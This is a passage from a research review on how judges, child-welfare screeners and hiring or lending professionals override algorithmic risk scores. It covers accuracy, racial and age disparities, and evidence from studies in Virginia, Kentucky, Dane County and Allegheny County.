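Some of this contrast comes from sorting judges by their results, which will put some lucky ones in the better group. But the judges' records were stable over time, which suggests that luck is only part of the explanation.

The written reports include some of the information involved, such as a missing telephone number, an out-of-state address, a detailed description of the charge, and warnings from the pretrial officer, none of which the tool used. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. The weaker judges were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged by the officer with an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct.

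In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker ones put more on demographic facts, including race.

The two groups also set different conditions. The weaker judges were about 10 points more likely to require money bail, and they did particularly badly when they used it. Release in those cases depends on the defendant's money as well as on the judge, so a risky defendant may go free while a safer one stays in jail because he can't afford bail. The better judges used supervision more often (by 13 points), as well as drug and alcohol conditions (by 9 points). If drug treatment prevents some misconduct, part of the better judges' success may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting what they would do, and the study's measure counts both as skill.

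The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to shocking cases. After handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, judges released 5.4 percentage points fewer defendants over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The later defendants had no connection to that case, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. The misconduct rate barely changed, so the extra detention achieved little.

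Releases fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges but did not fall among the better ones. A simple calculation from the standard errors suggests that this difference is only borderline significant. The researchers attribute the reaction to a vivid memory that makes later defendants look dangerous. Fear of blame could produce much the same pattern, because a judge who has just seen another judge's lenient decision go badly wrong has a new reason to avoid leniency.

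### Evidence from New York and elsewhere

The judges in this study saw the tool's scores. Earlier research compared judges with a model they had never seen, so it addressed a different question. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict defendants' behaviour and simulated the results of following it. The model substantially outperformed judges working alone. Like Angelova and colleagues, Kleinberg's team used differences in leniency between judges to address the selective labels problem.

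Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in a national dataset. They then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, to see where judges went wrong. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated "noise" as signal. Angelova and colleagues later reached nearly the same conclusion about most of the judges they studied, even though those judges had a risk score.

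Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set a stricter standard for calling a decision a mistake. Researchers don't know what a judge wants or everything the judge has seen. A judge who releases someone who looks risky in the data may have misjudged the risk, but may also have known something reassuring or have cared more about avoiding needless detention. Rambachan identified the conditions under which the data can rule out the last two explanations, and developed a statistical test for doing so.

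Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges "make systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct risk", as quoted by Courthouse News in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The 20% includes only judges whose decisions the test could not explain in any other way, so some of the other 80% may also have predicted badly. It does not conflict with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city, which is an estimate of how many judges did worse than one particular tool.

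### Is the measure fair to judges?

Most of the misconduct recorded in the study of overrides was new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. Suppose a judge realises that a defendant's long record reflects heavy policing in his neighbourhood and releases him despite a high score. If police then arrest him for a minor offence, the release counts as a failure in the study, even though the judge may have been right about how dangerous the defendant was.

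Angelova and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They repeated the analysis with missed court dates alone, which depend much less on patrols, and found broadly similar results. They also ran one version with new violent arrests alone and another that weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, so that a missed hearing no longer counted as much as an assault. In the weighted version, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Biased policing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may affect its size.

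Judges might also have aims other than preventing misconduct. A judge might release a father so that he can keep his job, knowing he is a slightly worse risk than someone who stays in jail. In this city that would not be a good defence, because the law allowed bail judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they affected the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether judges were deliberately lenient towards particular groups by repeating the comparison within categories of race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every category, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

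These checks cannot detect leniency based on something outside the data, such as a sick child at home. Mandated human review is also usually supposed to correct the tool. A judge who bends the law for a good reason is correcting the law instead, though some readers may think the law is too narrow and that the judge has not made an error.

The objection is much stronger outside bail. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider punishment, rehabilitation and leniency towards the young as well as the risk of a new crime, so a sentence that looks like a bad forecast may be a good decision. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit such settings.

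It is harder to tell how far the results apply to other cities. The judges in this study usually decided from the written report before the hearing began. Defendants appeared by video from the jail, hearings generally took less than five minutes, and a prosecutor was almost never there. Judges with so little information have few chances to discover what the tool has missed. A judge who hears proper arguments from both sides might learn more useful information that the tool lacks, but would also see more of the irrelevant details that seem to have misled the weaker judges here.

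Given the research from New York and the national data, this city's judges were probably not unusually bad at prediction. But those studies did not examine cases in which judges saw a score and overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still describe the evidence on such overrides as limited.

### Why Dane County points the other way

In the Dane County trial, the commissioners appeared to be more accurate than the PSA would have been alone. The cutoffs explain much of the apparent conflict with the evidence above.

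Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them, without adjusting them to match the commissioners' leniency. Those recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' own decisions. A tool with a harsh cutoff will recommend bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks people well.

The invented example from the start of this section shows how much this can matter. Suppose six of the ten people whom both the judge and the tool would detain are harmless. The table adds a stricter version of the same tool, which releases only 70 people. It would detain ten more people than before, two of whom would have committed misconduct.

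| | People released | Released people who commit misconduct | People detained needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 12 | 14 | 26 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 80 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Same tool with a stricter cutoff | 70 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

The tool does better than the judge when both release 80 people and worse when its cutoff is stricter, although it ranks the defendants identically in both cases. With the stricter cutoff, the result also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. If misconduct counts twice as much as needless detention, the stricter tool does better, with 36 error points to the judge's 38. The Dane County result for new arrests also depended on the weights.

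The tools differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own instrument, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of a modern machine-learning model. The PSA uses the same formula everywhere and may have done poorly at telling higher-risk from lower-risk defendants in Dane County, so it was probably easier for a commissioner there to do better than the tool.

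The studies also defined the decision differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant who paid bail and went home counted as released. In Dane County, a defendant in the same situation counted as having received cash bail, and the decision was an error if he would have behaved well without it. The Dane County errors therefore include some cases where the defendant paid a few hundred dollars but was not kept in jail. The Dane County analysis also tested new arrests, missed court dates and violent arrests separately, while the main results from the mid-Atlantic city combine missed court dates with arrests of any kind.

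Dane County's commissioners probably also had better information, since they sometimes heard from lawyers before deciding. This may have given them more chances to catch what the PSA missed, but the trial did not test this.

Ben-Michael and colleagues relied on random assignment and bounded the outcomes they could not observe, so their conclusions need few assumptions but are often indefinite. Angelova and colleagues got more definite answers by assuming that the trend line across judges continues in the same direction beyond the data. Their estimates will be off if the line bends there.

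Both results could be true. A tool may rank defendants better than most judges and still lead to worse decisions because officials have attached too harsh a policy to it. In Dane County, commissioners who often refused to require cash bail may have been making up for a harsh cutoff more than catching errors in individual forecasts. That is a benefit of having a human in charge, but the county could have gotten some of it by changing the cutoff.

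## Do judges apply the scores evenly to different defendants?

Among defendants with the same risk score, judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants, and young defendants shorter sentences than older ones. Both patterns are examples of disparate deviation, which means departing from a tool's recommendations at different rates for different groups of people with the same score. This can be unfair even if overrides improve results on average, because judges' leniency may mostly benefit one group. It can also be defensible, since the law sometimes allows judges to consider factors that the score leaves out.

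### How Virginia used risk scores at sentencing

The most detailed evidence comes from Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), which updates their 2019 working paper. In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a tool to identify those least likely to reoffend.

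Courts across the state began using it on July 1, 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. If the total fell below a cutoff, the officer ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. Judges could find the score itself on a later page.

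Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who departs from them has to give a written reason. Ticking the box recommending diversion meant that either diversion or the usual jail or prison term would comply with the guidelines. A judge could therefore follow the recommendation or override it without having to explain why.

Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defense lawyers had often agreed on a sentence before the judge saw the file. So prosecutors were responsible for some of what the study attributes to judges.

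### Did the recommendations change sentences?

To test whether the box mattered, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were similar in age, race and criminal record. In the 2019 paper, those just above the cutoff, who had no recommendation for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. The difference in sentence length was 1.75 months, against an average of about 11 months, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article.

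Judges still overrode most recommendations for diversion. According to the 2019 paper, they diverted 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of those it did not. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy* cites the study for override rates of 57% and 27%. The first is close to the 56% implied by the 2019 paper, but the second is well above the paper's 16%.

The tool did not reduce incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes for eligible defendants with the change for everyone else, using about 64,600 cases from the two years before and the two years after the tool was introduced. Relative to the others, eligible defendants' incarceration rate rose by 1.0 percentage point (standard error 0.9) and their sentences grew by about 4% (standard error 2). Neither change was statistically significant. Judges had become more lenient towards people with the box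 ticked and harsher towards people without it, and these effects offset each other.

Public safety did not detectably improve either. The 2019 paper found a statistically significant rise in reoffending of about one percentage point. The published article's appendix estimates a rise of 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.5) in new felony convictions within three years, which could be due to chance.

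Part of the reason may be that the tool predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.58, so it ranked only 58 of every 100 pairs of people correctly. Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning model, which used more information, reached just 0.59. They expect lower AUCs here than for most instruments because everyone scored had committed a fairly similar nonviolent crime.

Judges also paid less attention to the tool over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but the share gradually fell to 35–40% by 2017. In a 2018 survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and one judge compared doing so to going to psychics.

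### A tool that shortened the sentences it could only lengthen

Virginia had introduced another tool a year earlier, in July 2001, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. It could only make the guidelines harsher. Higher scores raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged.

The tool worked as the commission intended around the first cutoff. People just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than people just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. But among everyone convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points after the tool was introduced, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges must have reduced sentences for people with low scores more than they increased them for people with high scores.

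Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism. Several judges told them that a low score gives them a second opinion to point to, which resembles Albright's later explanation for the behaviour of Kentucky's judges. It seems less likely that judges learned from the scores that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because the tool only ranked offenders against one another and gave no probability of reoffending.

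The sex-offender results come from the 2019 paper and do not appear in the 2024 abstract. Sex offenders made up only 3% of the felony cases, so these results are based on a small group.

### Same score, different sentence

The next table shows how much sentences differed by race and age among people who had a nonviolent risk score in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. The percentages are calculated from the estimates in the appendix and are approximate, partly because Stevenson and Doleac counted every sentence shorter than two weeks, including no jail, as two weeks.

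| Comparing people who had the same | Black defendants' sentences | Sentences for people under 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Risk score and guideline sentence | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Risk score, guideline sentence and judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| All of these, and predicted risk in a more detailed model | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The guidelines, which reflect the offense and the criminal record, account for nearly half of the racial gap in the first row. Differences between judges account for little of the rest. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score, guideline sentence, and judge.

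The gap might be explained by real differences in risk that judges noticed and the tool missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this using their machine-learning model, which included race as a predictor, and the gap did not shrink (last row). Judges may still have responded to facts that no database records, such as how a defendant behaved in court, and better lawyers may have negotiated better pleas for some defendants.

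Versions of the study differ on where the racial gap appears. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants with high scores than similar white defendants, with no clear difference among people with low scores. A later abstract, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Virginia Courts’ Algorithmic Recidivism Risk Assessment Failed to Lower Incarceration Rates*, reports that judges were more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white.

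Ho, a management scholar who led a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, agrees with the later abstract. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, an undated press release about Ho's study, says that when the tool recommended alternatives to incarceration, judges disproportionately denied them to Black defendants. Black offenders received alternatives about 6% less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

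Ho is more positive about the tool itself, and concludes that following it reduces both incarceration and reoffending. Low-risk people avoided jail more often when they had a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall fall in incarceration, but these findings could both be true if judges were harsher towards everyone else. The evidence on reoffending is weaker. Ho found that about 14% of people reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with about 26% when judges incarcerated them instead. But judges may have overridden the tool for the people who looked most likely to reoffend, so the difference does not show how many of those people would have reoffended if judges had followed it.

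### What if judges had followed every recommendation?

A gap among people with the same score does not show that the tool made sentencing less equal, because judges might have treated these groups differently even without it. Stevenson and Doleac therefore also looked at how the gaps changed when the tool was introduced.

Relative to older defendants, people under 23 became 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences grew by about 12%. The tool had pushed judges to treat young defendants more harshly, but the judges mostly resisted.

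The racial gap did not detectably change statewide, although the 2019 paper could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the tool, the paper found a relative increase of about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac called this a red flag, but hesitated to generalise from it because judges who respond strongly to a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

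They then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The answer depends on what "following" means, since the tool recommended an unspecified alternative for low-risk people and nothing for anyone else. The appendix gives results for four definitions, as percentage-point changes in the incarceration rate.

| Simulated rule | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older people | Black, relative to white |
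|---|---|---|---|
| No low-risk person goes to jail or prison | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Low-risk people facing jail avoid it, and those facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As in the second rule, and everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guideline range | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| As in the third rule, but low-risk people facing prison also avoid jail | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

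Every version of the rule would have been much harsher on young defendants than judges were. The only statistically significant racial difference is under the first version, where Black defendants' sentences would have grown by about 18% relative to white defendants'.

The third rule raises incarceration, presumably because it gives everyone above the cutoff an average sentence, and an average that includes some jail terms is always above zero. People whom judges had spared despite a high score are therefore incarcerated under this rule.

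Black defendants and young defendants both tend to have high scores. At the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to score as low risk, and people aged 23 or over were 15 points more likely than younger people. If Virginia's judges had followed the tool strictly, the age gap in sentencing would have changed much more than the racial gap, because without the tool they already sentenced Black defendants more harshly but had usually been more lenient with young defendants.

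### Kentucky's wider gap

Kentucky's recommendations appear to have created a racial gap in bail decisions that barely existed before. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2019 working paper by Albright that documented growing racial disparities after the state's reform. The March 2024 version of the study gives detailed estimates.

Before the 2011 law, judges released 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. This difference of about 8 points (standard error 3.5) appeared across the whole range of scores that qualified for the recommendation. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, showed no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

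The scores explain only part of the statewide racial gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to be released without money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

Albright's April 2025 abstract still reports that recommendations change decisions, but it no longer mentions race, and the paper's outline has no section on it. The 8-point result is best read as a finding from an earlier version, though its omission doesn't mean it was withdrawn. Stevenson's 2018 study independently supports the broader pattern, since she found that the reform had less effect in places with more Black defendants.

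### How equal treatment can produce a gap

A gap like Kentucky's can arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In a hypothetical state with two counties, every defendant has the same score, the tool recommends leniency for all of them, and neither county's judge considers race. County A's judge follows 80% of the recommendations and sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants. County B's judge follows 50% and sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants.

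| | White defendants treated leniently | Black defendants treated leniently |
|---|---|---|
| County A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| County B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Whole state | 74 of 100 (74%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

The statewide gap is 18 percentage points, although there is no gap in either county. A single county with 100 white and 100 Black defendants would have the same totals if its judge followed 74% of the recommendations for white defendants and 56% for Black defendants, but that judge would be treating people unequally.

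An auditor who checked one judge at a time would find that the judge in the single county favours white defendants but would find nothing wrong in counties A and B, while an auditor who looked only at state totals would see the same problem in both states. The remedies also differ. The gap between counties A and B would close if county B's judge began following 80% of recommendations, but the judge in the single county could follow more recommendations overall and still favour white defendants.

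Differences between judges seem to explain most of the 8-point gap in Kentucky, as in the state with two counties. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. When Albright allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. On average, a judge whose caseload had a 10-point higher share of Black defendants had a 4.1-point smaller response to the recommendation.

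Taken together, Kentucky's judges ignored leniency recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, but most of the difference came from which judges ignored them. Summaries can easily omit this last detail, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's does.

Virginia looks more like the single county, because most of the racial gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same judge. The comparison is inexact, because Albright measured how much a new recommendation changed bail decisions, while the Virginia figures describe differences in sentences after the tool was already in use.

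Equal treatment within each county does not settle whether a system is fair, either. Black defendants in the invented state are still less likely to get leniency than white defendants with the same score. County B's judge might also be stricter because of who lives there. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less politically if a released defendant was rearrested. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural, so some other difference between rural and urban counties could be responsible.

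### Can a score itself prompt unequal treatment?

It is hard to tell from court records whether a judge interprets the same score differently for different defendants, because no two real defendants are identical. Experiments can avoid this problem by holding everything else constant.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of the same case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

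Including the risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The researchers had tentatively expected judges to treat the two defendants differently, but they had not expected the risk information to have opposite effects. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the information may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. The judges were responding to a written case, so the experiment shows how they might read a score, but not how large the effect would be in court.

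Green and Chen found something similar for race in 2019, in an online experiment with members of the public. Showing participants a risk assessment led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants also could not reliably judge the tool's accuracy or their own.

The Dane County trial, which involved real decisions, found no significant effect of this kind, but its first-year estimates for each racial group were so imprecise that it might have missed a difference as large as Kentucky's 8 points.

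### When is an uneven override legitimate?

Youth is the best test of whether judges apply the scores evenly, because it makes a person riskier and arguably less to blame. Crime falls steeply with age, so risk instruments weight age heavily. Stevenson and Slobogin reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and found that age accounted for roughly 60% of it, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). Yet courts have long been more lenient with young offenders, on the grounds that they are more impulsive, more susceptible to peer pressure, and often grow out of crime.

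Sentencing law allows judges to consider blame as well as risk, and the score covers only risk, so a judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may still fully accept the forecast. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that Virginia's judges were mostly taking blame into account rather than mispredicting risk. They also found no sign that judges used overrides to correct the tool's forecasts. Among defendants with the same score, judges were no more likely to divert those whom the researchers' own model rated as safer.

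Leniency can lead to more crime, even when the law allows it. People who narrowly missed a recommendation for diversion tended to be locked up longer as a result. They were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than people who narrowly received the recommendation. For those under 23, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to be reliable. A legislature might reasonably accept some extra crime to keep young people out of prison, but a judge who overrides the score makes that choice for the legislature.

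The same override is harder to defend at a bail hearing. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge has no blame to weigh, and the only legal concerns are court appearance and public safety. A bail judge can properly release a 20-year-old against a recommendation if something in the case suggests that the score overstates the risk, but youth alone is a sign of higher risk. Stevenson and Doleac expect that bail judges are still reluctant to jail young people, and warn that researchers may mistake this reluctance for poor prediction. This reluctance does not explain the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the tool even among defendants in the same age group.

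Judges can weigh youth properly only if they know how much it contributes to the score. The Equal Justice Initiative quotes Stevenson as saying that people are labeled high risk "largely because they're 19 years old." A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may take them as a sign of a dangerous character, and could then punish a teenager more harshly for being young while believing that youth is a reason for mercy.

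Judges have no comparable justification for treating defendants differently by race, because no purpose of sentencing calls for a longer sentence for a Black defendant. Harsher treatment could be defended only if the tool underestimated Black defendants' risk, and Stevenson and Doleac's more detailed model did not support that. Heavy policing is more likely to make the tool overestimate their risk, by giving them longer records than their behaviour warrants. A judge correcting for this would be more lenient to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score, but Virginia's judges were harsher. Overrides can also narrow racial disparities, as those by child-welfare workers did.

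The evidence is less clear for poverty. Virginia's tool added points for being unemployed, which also contributed to the racial gap in scores. Judges partly offset this by giving unemployed people sentences about 9% shorter than those of others with the same score and guideline sentence. They may have sympathized with people who sold drugs or stole because they had no work, or thought it unfair to punish someone for being unemployed. But the judges in Skeem and colleagues' experiment became harsher towards a poor defendant when they saw risk information, so a legislature cannot count on judges to soften a tool's treatment of the poor. Virginia later removed employment and marital status from the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that this changed sentences, racial disparities or reoffending.

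Judges can apply a legitimate reason unfairly. Youth may justify treating a 20-year-old differently from a 40-year-old with the same score, but it doesn't justify jailing a Black 20-year-old and sparing a white one whose case is otherwise the same. To detect that pattern, an auditor would have to compare young defendants with one another, both within each judge's cases and across the state.

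## How far do findings about judges apply to other people reviewing AI?

Findings about judges apply only partly to caseworkers, recruiters, loan officers and police staff. Many of these reviewers can see more evidence than a bail judge, which should help them notice a system's mistakes. But most also have a boss, which may make them less willing to act on what they notice. The table compares the jobs, although practice varies between employers.

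| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Time per case | Evidence outside the system | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | No supervisor, but some face voters | Law | A few minutes | Charge, police account, sometimes lawyers | Released defendants only |
| Child-welfare screener | Supervisor | Family risk | Minutes | Caller's allegation, family records | Mainly investigated families |
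| Recruiter | Employer | Hiring | Varies | Interviews, references | People hired |
| Loan officer | Employer | Credit | Varies | Applicant's documents | Approved loans |
| Police or immigration officer | Supervisor | Investigation | Varies | Case files, further enquiries | Little on people in custody |

Feedback is poor in all these jobs because of the selective labels problem. A recruiter, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

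Expertise does not always help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted recruiting, describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern called "falling asleep at the wheel".

### When a fault produced the wrong scores

Child welfare provides an unusually direct test of whether reviewers catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 reflecting the risk that the agency would later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

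A technical fault then gave the tool wrong inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero for families that did have a history, so workers saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the display blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate. After visiting the families, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

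Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) warn in a follow-up, whose main title is also *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, that the fault did not affect cases at random. Families with understated scores seem to have been riskier than even their correct scores indicated. Their odds of investigation were about 70% higher than those of families with the same correct score. Once investigated, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. The extra investigations therefore look justified, but workers may have been responding to the allegation without noticing anything wrong with the score.

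After the tool's introduction, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the others, so the reviewers were not simply ignoring it.

Workers seem to have been worse at rejecting false alarms. In the 2022 regression, the odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged cases as for similar unflagged ones. Workers had appeared to correct these errors successfully in the 2020 analysis, where they investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases and 66% of all flagged cases. The investigations of wrongly flagged families were also less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, and the increase in investigations did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

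If the difference is real, fear of blame could explain it. An agency's failure to protect a child may end up in the news, while a needless investigation usually stays private. The approval rule also made it easier for a worker to accept a false alarm than to reject it.

### Why the screeners could catch these errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason for the workers' success. The correct family history was still in the county's data system, and workers had time to look at it. Many had also learned to screen cases before the tool existed. Workers who learn with a score on every case may not develop the same skill, but the study could not test this.

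The kind of error also matters, because a worker can look up a missing record on the day of the decision, but nobody can check that day whether a defendant will miss court next month. Most of the bail judges who did worse than their tool were trying to improve on a tool that was working properly, which is harder than correcting for faulty inputs. The Allegheny results are good evidence that people can protect against faulty inputs, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a sound forecast.

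### Did the screeners make the tool fairer?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same tool and concluded that workers had narrowed its racial gap. After the county supplied corrected data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations. The table shows the corrected share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, in cases where workers had a choice.

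| | Black children | White children | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the new one the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4% against 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

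Part of the difference in the racial gap comes from the cutoff, because following the tool alone would have meant investigating more children of both races. Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for this by using the tool to select the same number of cases as the workers did. Under that rule, 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the others would have been investigated, a gap of 15 points. The workers' gap was 9 points, the same as before the tool was introduced.

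The overall racial gap in Allegheny workers' decisions was smaller than the tool's because Black children tended to have higher scores and workers also gave weight to other things. But Fogliato and colleagues found that at the same score, cases involving Black children were more likely to lead to an investigation, both before and after the tool was introduced. Virginia's judges were likewise harsher on Black defendants with the same score.

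Any reviewer who puts less weight on such a score will narrow the gap, even without correcting any errors. Choosing families by lottery, for example, would remove it. The Allegheny workers' overrides were meaningful corrections only if their other information was better than the score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a study summary from the research lab GroupLens, describes a worker who used criminal and medical records only to look for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today." That is a sensible reason to discount an old record, but one example cannot show how often workers reasoned this way.

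### A trial in which people and a score did better together

The best evidence that reviewers can use a score well comes from a randomised trial in another American child-protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; latest version February 2026) studied 4,681 reported families. Teams of about five workers, led by a supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73% of these cases.

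Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the teams must have made better choices about which families to investigate. Unlike bail records, hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, which largely avoids the selective labels problem.

The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led them to focus on information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. The gains were greatest in complicated cases. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a German research institute, similarly found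 that human judgement was most important in ambiguous applications.

Legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That conclusion depends on more assumptions than the finding that injuries fell, which rests directly on random assignment.

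These workers had only minutes for each family, like bail judges, so more time cannot explain why their results were better than Dane County's. They did have a detailed allegation, records from several sources, and colleagues to discuss each case with. The study did not test which of these mattered most, although the score improved equity more in larger teams.

### Reviewers who work for the system's owner

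Recruiters and loan officers are the reviewers many of the new laws are most clearly meant to cover. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained AI models to predict the results. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or "lend" to. Their own pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers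 told the professionals which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the fair AI as the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italians.

Even so, participants often didn't follow the AI. When the grades differed by two points, they chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Their overrides lost most of the AI's benefit without removing its bias.

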